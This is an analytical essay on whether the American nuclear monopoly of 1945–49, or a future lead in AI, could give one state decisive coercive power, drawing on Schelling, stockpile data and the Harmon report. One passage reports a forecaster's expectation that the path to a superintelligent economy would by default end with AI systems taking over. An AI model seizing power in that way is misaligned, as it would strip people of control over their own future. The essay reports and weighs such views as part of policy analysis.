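# Whether a Nuclear Monopoly or a Lead in AI Gives One State Decisive Coercive Power over Others

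## The claim, the argument behind it and the terms it uses

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 16 July 1945, when it tested the first atomic device in New Mexico, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own in Kazakhstan. In those four years the two wartime allies became rivals. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, but the United States neither attacked the Soviets nor gave them an atomic ultimatum. Historians and political scientists still disagree about whether the Americans could have used their monopoly to rule other states and, if so, why they did not try. The question now also interests people outside those fields, because some of them expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to give whoever has it first a similar advantage.

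On 13 May 2026, a user of the social network X who posts under the name Dustin compared America's nuclear monopoly with the power AI could bring. The blogger Joe Huffman (2026) reproduced the whole post in *The Most Powerful Thing America Ever Did Wasn’t Building the Bomb*. Dustin began with Elon Musk's remark that after the Second World War the United States "could have basically taken over the world" because only it had nuclear weapons. Dustin argued that Rome, the Mongols, the British and the Ottomans used such advantages to conquer until they collapsed, whereas America had a bigger advantage than all of them combined and rebuilt the countries it had just defeated. Musk had called this behaviour "almost unprecedented", and Dustin called it unprecedented. Dustin expects AI to give a handful of people "a power advantage that makes nuclear monopoly look quaint", and asked whether it should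 go to the country that conquered when it could or the one that rebuilt when it did not have to. Huffman added that past performance guarantees nothing but is the way to bet in the absence of other data.

Musk's words are genuine, but they predate the post and are about national temperament, not AI. They come from Lex Fridman Podcast's *#400*, released on 9 November 2023, in which Fridman asked how the United States and China might avoid a war. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk answered that China has mostly looked inward and is unlikely to invade a lot of countries. He described the United States as another rare case of a powerful country that has not been acquisitive (the transcript, which warns that it may contain errors, has "inquisitive"). As evidence he gave the rebuilding of Europe and Japan and the Berlin Airlift, in which Western aircraft supplied West Berlin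 during a Soviet blockade. The airlift is also an awkward example, because it was a response to a blockade that the political scientist Paul Avey, in *Tempting Fate*, describes as a direct challenge to the American nuclear monopoly by a state that had no bomb.

### The argument in five premises

The post contains an argument, though Dustin did not lay it out as one. It has five premises, three about history and two about the near future:

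1. The monopoly gave the United States the capability to destroy any opponent without suffering retaliation.
2. A state with that capability can make other states do what it wants.
3. The United States could therefore have ruled other states, and held back by choice.
4. A lead in AI (the time by which one state's or company's most capable AI is ahead of the next) would give its holder as much power as the nuclear monopoly gave, or more.
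5. Only a few people would hold that lead, so what happened to everyone else would depend on what those few wanted.

The praise for American restraint depends on the premise that a capability to destroy is also a capability to compel, but neither Musk nor Dustin argues for that premise. The United States had the bomb and did not rule the world, either because it could not or because it chose not to. The years from 1945 to 1949 are evidence of restraint only if it chose not to. If atomic threats could not have made Stalin give up Poland, then the Americans passed up much less than Dustin supposes, and their record is a poor guide to what they or anyone else would do with an advantage that could force others to obey.

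Someone could reject everything Dustin believes about 1945 and still forecast, on evidence about AI, that a large enough lead would let one state dominate the rest. But they could no longer cite the nuclear monopoly as a precedent. Saying that an AI lead would be as powerful as that monopoly is alarming only if the monopoly did much to make other states obey.

Dustin also shifts from people to countries in the post. He predicts that a handful of people will hold the advantage, then asks which country readers would prefer. The American government of the 1940s had an elected president, a Congress that voted the money, and a public that wanted its soldiers home. Evidence about how that government behaved can't be applied to a much smaller group with fewer checks on it, such as the directors of a company, without further argument.

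Readers raised most of the weak points of Huffman's argument in the comments. One pointed out how few bombs the United States had at first. Another asked how a country that had bombed the world would then occupy it, and added that nobody has a monopoly on AI because several competing groups in different countries control it. A third attributed the rebuilding of Japan and Western Europe to the need for allies against communism, which would make it prudence rather than forbearance. A fourth thought the comparison with AI was silly because AI needs electricity and hardware, and nuclear weapons destroy both. These remarks are unsourced and settle nothing, but they show that someone can accept any one of the premises while doubting the next.

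Better-known people have made claims about AI that are close to Dustin's, though usually not the same. *Putin and Musk are right*, a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, states the premise about AI power most bluntly in the rest of its title, "Whoever masters AI will run the world". Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is about to be given "almost unimaginable power", but he means humanity as a whole, which would not give anyone an advantage over others. Luisa Rodriguez's summary of her interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo comes closer to Dustin's claim. On Kokotajlo's account, whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will get unprecedented economic and military advantages. Yet he expects that path to end,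 by default, with the AI systems taking over, after which what any group of people wanted would hardly matter.

### Force, threats and what makes a threat work

Musk also remarked that the Americans would not even have had to lose soldiers, conflating two ways of getting something from another country. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between taking what you want and making someone give it to you. Brute force is taking or destroying something directly, without needing the other side's consent, as the Soviet army did when it fought its way into Berlin in the spring of 1945. Coercion is getting another actor to do or not do something by threatening harm, while leaving the choice to that actor, as when a navy offers to spare a port if the city pays a ransom. Schelling observed that force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Coercion works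 only on someone who has something to lose and can avoid losing it by giving way.

Taking over a country by brute force requires soldiers to march in, disarm the police and run the ministries. If a country changes hands without an invasion, its government has given in to a threat, which is coercion. One of Huffman's readers described how a state might do this by destroying one country completely, then telling several others to surrender or end up the same way. Military professionals also confuse coercion with brute force. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction to the subject for military practitioners, criticises a draft American doctrine manual for using one of Schelling's words for coercion to describe brute force.

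Compellence is coercion that aims to make an actor change what it is doing or give something up. In 1990, for example, the United States tried to compel Iraq to withdraw from Kuwait, which Iraq had just invaded, but Iraq ignored the threats. Deterrence is coercion that aims to stop an actor from doing something it has not yet done. An American threat to drop atomic bombs on Soviet cities if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe would be a deterrent threat. In practice the two overlap, because the parties to a dispute often disagree about what the status quo is, and a threat that one government regards as purely defensive may look to the other like a demand.

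The distinction matters to the premise that the bomb compels, because the authorities who seem to support that premise make different claims. Avey quotes three of them. Bernard Brodie, one of the first strategists to write about nuclear weapons, held that an atomic monopoly would dissuade the other side from going to war unless it was directly attacked. That is a claim about deterrence, and a state deterred from war could still refuse to give anything up. Robert Pape went much further and thought coercive success "virtually assured" where nuclear capability is entirely one-sided and the coercer's power relatively unlimited. James Wirtz wrote that, according to theory, the United States should have great success in both deterring and compelling weaker states that cannot retaliate in kind. Taking over the world would require Pape's version, because it means making governments hand over things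 they already have. Avey sets these statements against a long record of states without nuclear weapons defying states that had them, and thinks it is probably harder to make an adversary act than to make it refrain. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist who finds that the larger arsenal does help in compelling, replies that compellence may well be harder than deterrence, but that this does not mean nuclear weapons contribute nothing to it.

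Whether a threat works depends on willingness as well as capability. Capability is what an actor could physically do. The United States had the capability to destroy Hanoi with nuclear weapons at any time in the 1960s. Willingness is whether an actor would use its capability, given its aims, its scruples and the losses it expects, and American presidents were not willing to win the Vietnam War in that way. The war's outcome was the opposite of what capability alone would have predicted. *Coercion Theory* treats it as coercion in reverse, since North Vietnam raised the losses required for victory above what the Americans would accept.

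The target can only guess at the other side's willingness to act. A threat's credibility is how likely the target thinks it is to be carried out. Schelling illustrates this in *The Art of Commitment* with two British examples. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had just recalculated whether to fight, because people expect a country to defend itself. Declaring war over Germany's attack on Poland was a matter of policy, and a state has to work to make a threat of that kind believable. An American threat in 1946 to destroy Moscow unless Soviet troops left Poland would have been much more like Britain's promise to fight for Poland than its promise to fight on the beaches.

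A believable threat can still fail if complying looks no safer than resisting. The target also needs assurance, which is a reason to believe that compliance will spare it from harm and further demands. A government that expects a second ultimatum as soon as it meets the first has little reason to meet the first. Schelling, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The instruments of war are more punitive than acquisitive*, treats assurance as just as necessary as the threat. He argues that the victim has to know what the coercer wants, may need to hear what the coercer does not want, and must be better off complying, given the penalty.

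### Monopoly, superiority and the ability to strike back

A state has a nuclear monopoly in a dispute when it has nuclear weapons and the other side has none. Because the term describes a relation between two parties, a monopoly can exist in a world with several nuclear powers, as it did in 1979 when China, which had nuclear weapons, fought Vietnam, which did not. The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949 was unusual because it held against every other state at once. A state has nuclear superiority when its arsenal is larger or better than that of an opponent that also has nuclear weapons, as the United States did over the Soviet Union through the 1950s. Studies of superiority are therefore only indirect evidence about monopoly, although an advantage that helps against an opponent with some bombs would presumably help at least as much against one with none.

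Nuclear superiority does not make a state safe if its rival has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A submarine that carries nuclear missiles and stays hidden at sea gives its owner this ability even if an attacker destroys every base on land. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that when both sides have it, each is vulnerable whatever it does, and that this makes both cautious. He recognised that the situation would be vastly different if one side could destroy the other's entire arsenal in a disarming strike. Avey extends this reasoning to states without nuclear weapons. If vulnerability makes states cautious, these states should be the most cautious, and should concede everything short of the most extreme demands before risking a war. This is the best argument for the premise that nuclear weapons can compel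 other states, but it rests on what a frightened government should rationally do and has to be tested against what governments have actually done.

### Three meanings of "decisive"

People on both sides of the debate call the atomic bomb, and now AI, decisive, but they often mean different things by the word. It can mean that a weapon wins a war. The Allied victory over Germany in 1945, won without nuclear weapons, was decisive in this sense because it left no German government to bargain with.

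It can also mean that an advantage wins one dispute. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, whose work Avey cites, count a state as prevailing in a crisis if it gains concessions or if its opponent backs down from its demands. They find that nuclear states tend to prevail against nonnuclear ones. This standard is modest, because a government can back down over a border post or an inspection and still arm, trade and choose its allies as before. Greater military strength also does not guarantee success. The United States had far more powerful forces in Vietnam and still did not get what it was fighting for.

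Musk and Dustin mean something far larger, that one state could have governed the conduct of all the others. Nick Bostrom and other writers on AI call an advantage of roughly this size a decisive strategic advantage. Such a state would need many governments to obey it at once, on whatever questions it cared about, for as long as it meant to rule, and it would need to detect disobedience. Statistics about crises cannot show that any nuclear power could do this, because a government that concedes in one crisis may still defy that power in the next. Victory in war does not show it either. The United States governed Japan after August 1945, but with an occupying army and through a Japanese government that had already surrendered.

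Ruling by threat also gives other states a strong reason to get the weapon themselves. In 1956 Mao Zedong told colleagues that China needed the bomb if it did not want to be bullied. His remark partly supports Dustin, since Mao evidently believed that a nuclear monopoly gave its holder some power to compel others. But he did not submit, and China tested its first nuclear weapon eight years later.

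## What the American nuclear arsenal could do between 1945 and 1949

The premise that the monopoly let the United States destroy any opponent without suffering retaliation is about capability, so it is best tested against the bombs, aircraft to carry them, bases and usable targets the Americans had. Officials kept most of these facts secret at the time, and the public was badly wrong about them.

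### How many bombs there were

The Department of Energy (1993) declassified the official stockpile totals. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, lists higher numbers for every year.

| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

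Much of the gap may come from when each count was made. The NRDC figures are for the end of each year, and each falls between the department's total for that year and its total for the next, as it would if the department had counted in the summer. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle 2026), a student journal article on the American bomber force, puts the inventory at barely fifty in June 1948, which is consistent with a summer count. On either count, the United States had at most a few dozen bombs until 1948.

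Hardly anyone knew how small the arsenal was. In a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, complained that the public could not tell whether the country had five bombs or five hundred. According to the Evening Post's *500 Atomic Bombs a Year* (1945), the chemist Irving Langmuir said that the Americans were spending $500 million a year on bombs that cost $1 million each, enough for 500 a year. Such exaggerated figures may have had little effect on Stalin. Avey thinks Soviet spies almost certainly gave their leaders the general outline of American war plans.

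### Getting a bomb to its target

Stored bombs had to be assembled before use. In 1948 an Air Force crew of thirty-nine needed nearly two days to assemble one, and Avey reports that in the middle of that year the available teams could prepare only two bombs a day. Until 1948 only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry them. Avey counts thirty to thirty-five of these between 1946 and mid-1948, all in one group at Roswell, New Mexico, while Battle counts twenty-two in 1947.

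The B-29 could not fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back. Sandboxx, a military news site, gives it a combat radius of about 1,500 miles with an atomic bomb, so a crew bound for Moscow would have had to take off from Britain or somewhere further east. Planners in 1948 chose bases in England, Egypt and Okinawa. But Battle found that the Cairo-Suez area had only one runway long enough for the B-29, and that officers doubted it could handle a fully loaded aircraft. They rated the British runways "inadequate". Air Force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would have to fly one-way missions. The B-36, which could reach the Soviet Union from American soil, began entering service in June 1948, but it was unreliable, and Sandboxx dates its full operational use to 1951.

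Crews also had to find the target and hit it. In August 1945 American intelligence officers relied on the 1939 Soviet census and, for some cities, on 1927 maps. By 1947 the Air Force had a list of 4,000 industrial targets in the Soviet Union, many of which its crews could not have located. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the long-range bomber force, in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack. Avey, citing the historian Edward Kaplan, reports that no crew hit the target. Over 303 runs the median miss was 10,100 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to have destroyed the target.

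The Americans knew very little about Soviet air defences. They believed the Soviets had up to 15,000 anti-aircraft guns but could not judge how skilled the gunners were, and they had no fighters with the range to escort bombers to their Soviet targets. According to Battle, a Pentagon evaluation group estimated in early 1950 that the bomber force would lose half its aircraft in a daylight raid and a third at night.

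### How many bombs the planners wanted

Within weeks of Japan's surrender, Army Air Forces staff estimated how many atomic bombs they would need to cripple the Soviet Union at the start of a war (War Department, 1945). They listed 66 important cities and picked out 15 that held the bulk of Soviet industry. They thought three well-placed bombs would throw a modern city of any size into chaos. A few of the 15 needed fewer than three, so the total came to 39. They added ten bombs for bases the enemy might set up within reach of the United States and ten for choke points such as the Suez Canal, for a total of 59.

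To allow for failures, they assumed that 35 per cent of the bombers would be lost and that about three-quarters of the bombs from the rest would fall close enough to their targets. On these assumptions, about 48 per cent of the bombs would take effect, so the minimum stockpile was 59 divided by 0.48, or 123. The same calculation for all 66 cities gave 466.

General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, thought these numbers were too high. He wrote that Hiroshima had ceased to exist as a city even though the area of total destruction was considerably smaller than the planners were asking for.

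Their method gives a rough estimate of what the real arsenal could have done in the first month of a war. It multiplies the number of bombs in stock by the share that crews could have assembled and flown from a forward base, then by the share of those that would have exploded on target. No source gives a figure for the first share, so the 70 per cent used here is an assumption for illustration. The 48 per cent used for the second is the planners' own assumption. For 1948 the result is 50 × 0.70 × 0.48, or about 17 bombs exploding on target.

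| Year | Bombs in stock (official count) | Ready in a month (70%, assumed) | On target (48% of those, assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 1947 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| 1948 | 50 | 35 | 17 |
| 1949 | 170 | 119 | 57 |

The fair comparison is with 39 and 59, since 123 already allows for losses. The arsenal falls far short until 1949, when it is large enough for the 15 cities but still just misses the full minimum. The assumed shares hardly matter for 1947, because 13 bombs could not have covered 15 cities even if every one had hit, but they matter a good deal for the later years. If assembly teams could still prepare only two bombs a day in 1949, they would have had 60 ready after a month, and about 29 would have hit their targets, too few for the 15 cities. But if Groves was right that one bomb was enough to ruin a city, the 17 of 1948 would have been sufficient.

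### The war plans and the Harmon report

American war planners usually assumed more atomic bombs than the country had. Broiler, a plan of late 1947, called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow. The planners did not know the size of the stockpile and expected at least 100 bombs, about twice as many as existed the following summer. Halfmoon, drawn up in 1948, called for some seventy atomic strikes in the opening attacks, again more than the United States could have carried out. Trojan, in January 1949, was closer to the actual stockpile, with 147 bombs assigned to seventy cities and 170 in stock that year. Its successor, Offtackle, called for 220 bombs on 104 cities, but the Pentagon's evaluators found that Strategic Air Command could support only a third of the flights required.

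In October 1948 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, asked what such an offensive would do to the Soviet war effort. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General H. R. Harmon of the Air Force. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), covers the first phase of Trojan, which Strategic Air Command hoped to complete in about thirty days. The officers expected it to kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. They also expected a temporary loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity, with oil refining suffering most.

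The 1949 Harmon Report concluded that atomic bombing would not "bring about capitulation" by the Soviet Union or critically weaken its leaders' power over the people. Most Soviet citizens would conclude that their government's propaganda about foreigners had been right, and would fight harder. The bombing would not seriously slow the Red Army's first advances into Western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel shortages would hamper it later.

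These conclusions are more damaging to the premise because the committee's assumptions favoured the bombers. Harmon and colleagues had orders to leave aside the chances of delivery, so they assumed that every bomb would arrive. An archival copy of the report shows that they also assumed a circular error of 3,000 feet, less than a third of the error in LeMay's exercise.

The report's finding about capitulation is weaker evidence than its finding about factories. The Joint Chiefs agreed with the report in general, but said that nobody could firmly evaluate psychological reactions and that the committee was offering informed opinion. That opinion was reasonable, because the Soviet Union had just lost more than twenty million people to a German invasion without surrendering. Harmon and his colleagues called the bomb the only means of doing rapid and serious damage to the Soviet war economy, and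 wanted as many bombs as possible ready for early use. But they doubted that this damage would end a war without armies to follow it up.

### The Red Army and the problem of occupation

The Americans did not have those armies in Europe. By 1948 they had about 114,500 soldiers and airmen on occupation duty in Germany, including the equivalent of two combat divisions. In March 1949 the British estimated that the West could muster ten divisions and some brigades against a Soviet attack. Avey puts Soviet strength at 30 to 35 divisions in Eastern Europe and another 135 to 140 at home.

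The comparison exaggerates the imbalance. American intelligence rated a Soviet rifle division at half the combat power of an American infantry division, and many Soviet units were below full strength. Some estimates also understated the difficulties a Soviet offensive would meet. Avey does not think these corrections change the result. NSC 20/4, the policy paper President Truman approved in November 1948, estimated that the Soviet Union could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. Other analysts thought two months would be enough.

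American planners therefore expected that, if war came, the troops in Germany would retreat from the continent. Bombers would attack Soviet industry from the edges of Europe and Asia while the United States raised an army to retake the lost territory. Avey describes this as a repeat of the Second World War, with atomic bombs in place of the large bomber fleets. Bombs could wreck a refinery in Baku, but they could not remove a Soviet garrison from Paris without wrecking the city, and governing Russia would have required troops on the ground.

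This evidence supports the premise only in part. A small country with two or three large cities and no powerful friends could not have countered even the arsenal of 1947. The Soviet Union could not seriously threaten the American homeland either, but Stalin could respond to an attack on Moscow by seizing America's allies in Western Europe, whose industry the Americans considered vital to their own security.

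### Christiano's case that the lead was decisive

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), came to a different view in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, where he examined the bomb as an example of sudden technological change. He estimated that nuclear weapons took about four years to make and another four to overtake conventional explosives by a wide margin.

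Christiano's argument is about cost. He took a manufacturing cost of $25 million a bomb from AI Impacts, a research group, and supposed that each bomb killed about 100,000 people, or $250 a death. His figure for conventional firebombing was £5,000 a death, or perhaps $10,000. During the war, the expense of the Manhattan Project cancelled out this advantage, so atomic and conventional bombing cost about the same. By 1950, with more than 100 bombs to spread the expense over, atomic bombing was about ten times cheaper. Christiano concluded that a four-year lead amounted to a decisive strategic advantage and guessed that a two-year lead would not. He said he was unsure of the history and asked for corrections.

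One reader doubted that slow bombers could have got even one bomb past the new jet fighters, and pointed out that the United States had fewer than 100 bombs even in 1948. Another argued that the Americans could not have used their whole stockpile without disarming themselves, and that the Red Army would have responded by marching west. He added that the Soviet nuclear programme was scattered over secret sites that only hydrogen bombs or accurate missiles could have destroyed. He thought the American advantage would have become decisive after ten years rather than four.

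The objection about delivery is overstated in this form, since even the Pentagon's pessimistic 1950 estimate was that half the bombers would survive a daylight raid. The objection about hidden sites is right that secrecy protected them, because the Americans had no agents inside the Soviet Union to find a reactor. It is probably wrong that an atomic bomb lacked the power to wreck a reactor whose location they knew.

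A defender of Christiano's conclusion replied that the low numbers prove little, because the United States had decided not to exploit its lead. Had it kept producing bombs and bombers at a wartime pace, it would have had far more of both. He also argued that it needed only enough strikes to make each government surrender, and that a dozen well-maintained bombs would have sufficed in 1948. His point about production is better than his claim about a dozen bombs. The Harmon report is strong evidence against that claim, since it predicted that an attack more than ten times as large would not bring surrender.

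### Whether a faster build-up would have changed the answer

In late July 1945 Groves expected output to rise from three bombs a month in August to seven in December, and further in 1946, according to *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*. Sandboxx puts the real maximum at about three a month. Production then slowed as staff left and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army. Over 1946 and 1947 the Americans would have made 72 bombs at three a month, or 168 at seven. With the shares assumed earlier, they could have put about 24 bombs on target at the end of 1947 at the lower rate, or 56 at the higher. At the higher rate they would have reached their mid-1949 position about eighteen months earlier.

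A larger stockpile would have needed aircraft and crews to match, and demobilisation had cut the Air Force from 230 groups to 55 by 1947, only two of them fully effective. Like much of the arsenal's weakness, this came from decisions by a government that wanted to bring its soldiers home and balance its budget. The stockpile figures therefore show what the United States could do at short notice, not the most it could have built. But more bombs would not have provided an army of occupation, and Harmon's committee doubted that even 147 bombs, all delivered, would bring surrender. The committee left open how much more damage a sustained campaign might do.

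### How long officials thought they had

To exploit its nuclear lead, as advocates of preventive war urged, the American government needed to know when the lead would end. The historian Michael Gordin collected the forecasts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Groves told the War Department in September 1945 that the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years to build a bomb at a normal peacetime pace, but in November he told the Senate fifteen to twenty. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz said in 1946 that another country could build one in five. In 1948 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, still expected the Soviets to be without one "for a long time to come". That September, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that mid-1953 was the probable date of a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 the earliest possible.

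People with more secret information tended to make less accurate forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. Groves knew that the Americans and their partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles but did not account for Stalin's ability to force an impoverished country to overcome them, however much its people suffered. Groves also seems to have ignored Soviet espionage, though he knew more about it than anyone. Forecasters often did not specify whether they meant a working reactor, a test or a usable stockpile, and many kept saying "five years" as the years passed.

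When the CIA made its estimate, the official stockpile was about fifty bombs and growing quickly, and American planners could reasonably expect several years in which they had a large arsenal and the Soviet Union had none. On the assumptions used earlier, the United States needed about 116 bombs in stock to destroy the fifteen priority cities, and it passed that number around the beginning of 1949. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that August. The United States therefore had both of the things that Musk and Dustin assume, a monopoly and enough bombs to use it against the Soviet Union, for only about eight months. Its advantage outlasted the monopoly, because the test did not give Stalin an arsenal.

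## Why the power to destroy does not by itself compel

Dustin's second premise is that a state able to destroy any opponent can make other states do what it wants. Whether a threat works depends on how the threatened government sees it, and most of the theory on that subject goes back to Schelling.

Schelling observed that brute force can achieve only what requires no collaboration from the other side. A policeman can knock a man out, but to make him walk to jail, the policeman needs a hold that hurts until he walks. Bombers cannot hold an election, disband an army or collect taxes, so the state that owns them has to frighten other people into doing these things.

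In Schelling's account, the bomb changed the order of events. In earlier wars between roughly equal powers, an attacker usually had to beat the enemy's army before it could do decisive harm to the people behind it. In 1847 the Americans captured Mexico City first and then traded it for the territory they wanted. A state with nuclear weapons can do terrible harm without winning a battle, so it can make its threat before any battle. Schelling thought mass killing was already possible without the bomb. Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and he thought the Americans could probably have exterminated its people by slower means. But killing people gains the coercer nothing directly, and helps only if the survivors, or people who fear being next, decide to obey.

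### When a target gives in

A government that receives a threat has to compare two bad outcomes. If it refuses, it expects to lose p × L, where p is the chance it sees of punishment and L is the loss from that punishment. If it complies, it gives up something worth V, and it still runs a chance q that the coercer will harm it or demand more anyway, at a further loss of M. It concedes when

p × L > V + q × M

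Suppose that L and M are both 100, V is 10, and the government trusts the coercer completely, so q is zero. Complying then means a loss of 10. If the government sees a 2 per cent chance of punishment, its expected loss from refusing is 2, so it refuses. If it sees a 20 per cent chance, its expected loss from refusing is 20, so it complies. Now suppose it also sees a 15 per cent chance that the coercer will come back after the government complies. Its expected loss from complying rises to 10 + 15 = 25, so it refuses even though the chance of punishment is still 20 per cent.

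A larger arsenal does give a state more leverage, but only if the target expects to be safer by complying. If the same bombs would do the damage in either case, L and M are equal, and dividing both sides by L turns the condition into p − q > V/L. With L and M at 1,000 instead of 100, the distrustful government concedes, because 0.05 is more than 0.01. But if it thinks punishment is as likely after compliance as after refusal, p − q is zero and no arsenal is big enough to make it concede.

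Good faith is harder to show in compellence than in deterrence. A state that deters an invasion shows good faith every day that it does not shoot, but a state that demands a withdrawal has to promise that it will not demand another. Schelling could think of little to support such a promise except a long record of keeping one's word. The promise is especially hard to believe from a nuclear monopolist, because its victim cannot punish it for breaking its word.

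The threat itself also raises V. A government that gives up something minor under a public threat shows everyone watching that threats work, so it may fight for a thing it would otherwise have abandoned. In the 1950s, America's Nationalist allies held Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast. Schelling remarked that almost everyone in America would have been relieved if an earthquake had sunk it. But John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, used to say that although the United States had no vital interest in the island, it could not accept evacuating it under duress.

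### Why a target may not believe the threat

So far p has been whatever the target happens to believe. A sensible target will work it out by asking whether the coercer would gain from carrying out the threat after it had failed. Schelling illustrated this with a scene from the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*. A pirate captain holds a knife to a prisoner's throat to make him say where the money is. The prisoner keeps quiet and the mate laughs, because all three know that the prisoner can't tell them where it is if the captain cuts his throat.

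A deterrent threat partly avoids this problem, since the coercer can set up a tripwire and leave the first move to the other side. If deterrence works, the threat is never carried out. To compel, the coercer has to act first and set a deadline. Schelling thought that threatening to throw a large bomb "unless somebody moves" would not work so well, because nobody believes the threat until the bomb is in the air, and by then the damage is done.

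He preferred pressure that builds slowly, that the coercer can sustain, and that stops when the target complies. In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans and meant to keep it. President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left, and the French withdrew. Unlike an atomic attack, withholding supplies put almost no burden on the Americans and could be reversed at any time.

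Still, carrying out a threat can help a coercer if others are watching. In one of Schelling's examples, from Xenophon, a Persian commander burned several villages and then sent prisoners into the hills to warn the other tribes that theirs would be next. One of Huffman's readers imagined a nuclear state doing the same to whole countries. This is a serious objection, since a state that meant to rule many others would have a reason to make an example of one. But making an example works only if the survivors believe that obedience would have saved the victims. It also requires a first victim that the coercer can destroy without provoking the others to unite against it. In the 1940s that victim could hardly have been the Soviet Union, whose army could have responded by marching into Western Europe.

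Even a threat that nobody would choose to carry out can frighten people if events might get out of control. When Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959 that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if Western tanks tried to hold Berlin, he was suggesting that the launch would not depend on his judgement. Downes and Glaser's *Compelling with the Bomb* describes how ordinary fighting could create such a threat without anyone stating it. Troops with nuclear weapons might fire them by accident or without orders, and attacks on radars and command posts might persuade one side that it had to shoot first.

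During the American monopoly, there was very little danger of a nuclear attack that the president had not decided on. Crews still had to assemble the bombs before use, and the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons that could panic the United States into an attack. Stalin therefore had mainly to judge whether Truman was willing to use the bomb.

### Coercionists and sceptics

Political scientists disagree about how much these difficulties matter when only one side has the bomb. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Nuclear Coercion in Myth and Reality*, call those who think nuclear weapons bring great political leverage "nuclear coercionists". In terms of the condition, the coercionists' argument relies on L being large. If a nuclear attack would be a thousand times worse than losing the thing in dispute, a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack is enough to balance that loss. Beardsley and Asal, as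 Avey quotes them, argue that the mere possibility of escalation makes an opponent "eager to offer concessions".

Coercionists disagree about what the advantage is. For Beardsley and Asal, it comes from having nuclear weapons when the other side has none, and it shrinks or disappears once both have them. Kroenig finds that the side with the larger arsenal has an advantage among nuclear states too. As Downes and Glaser summarise his reasoning, a state able to do more damage than it would suffer will run greater risks. If so, a monopoly should also raise p, since a state that expects no nuclear retaliation has one less reason to hold back. Pape's stronger claim for one-sided nuclear threats combines the two points, since the target expects enormous harm and can do nothing comparable in return.

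The coercionists also have a psychological argument. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, thought that wars start more easily without nuclear weapons because leaders can convince themselves they will win with bearable losses. A leader can hope to save his cities from conventional bombers by shooting down most of them, but he would need to stop nearly all bombers carrying atomic weapons.

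Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argue that compellent threats are more likely to work if the challenger can credibly threaten to seize the thing in dispute, or can punish its opponent with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for doing either. A state cannot take or hold a province by destroying it. A nuclear attack also damages the coercer's own position, because it kills civilians, alarms allies and turns other states against the attacker.

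The concession condition can accommodate seizure. Let s be the chance that the coercer will take the disputed thing by force if the target refuses. Refusing now costs p × L + s × V, and the target concedes when

p × L > (1 − s) × V + q × M

In the first example, a government that saw a 2 per cent chance of punishment refused to give up something worth 10. If the coercer's army had a 90 per cent chance of taking it anyway, holding out would save only 1 on average, and the same 2 per cent chance of punishment would be enough to make the government give in. Schelling similarly wrote that when nobody doubts who would win a fight, the stronger side may be able to skip it and go straight to coercive bargaining, as Hitler did with Austria and Denmark.

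Sechser and Fuhrmann accept, according to Downes and Glaser, that nuclear weapons could give leverage if the challenger's conventional forces were too weak for its purposes, if the stakes were exceedingly high, or if the drawbacks of using the bomb became much smaller. They think such conditions are very rare. But the late 1940s came closer to meeting the first two than most later crises did, at least in Western Europe, where the Americans were badly outnumbered and thought their own security was at stake. That made an American threat to defend France believable, but it did much less to make believable a threat to take back Poland, whose loss the United States had already shown it could tolerate.

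Downes and Glaser think both camps neglect how governments end up in crises. A government that cares little about an issue, or is much weaker, usually gives way early or never starts the dispute. Those that stay in as the danger rises tend to be well matched in capability and in how much they care. By then both have already taken nuclear weapons into account, and the outcome depends on whether one of them learns during the crisis that the other cares more than it had thought. The nuclear balance should matter more directly when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did for Japan in August 1945. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, the version published in *Security Studies*, keeps this distinction between expected and surprise threats.

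When the Soviet Union defied the United States in 1948, it already knew that the Americans had the atomic bomb, so reminding it would have given it no new information. To work, an American threat had to show that Washington cared more about the dispute than Moscow had supposed.

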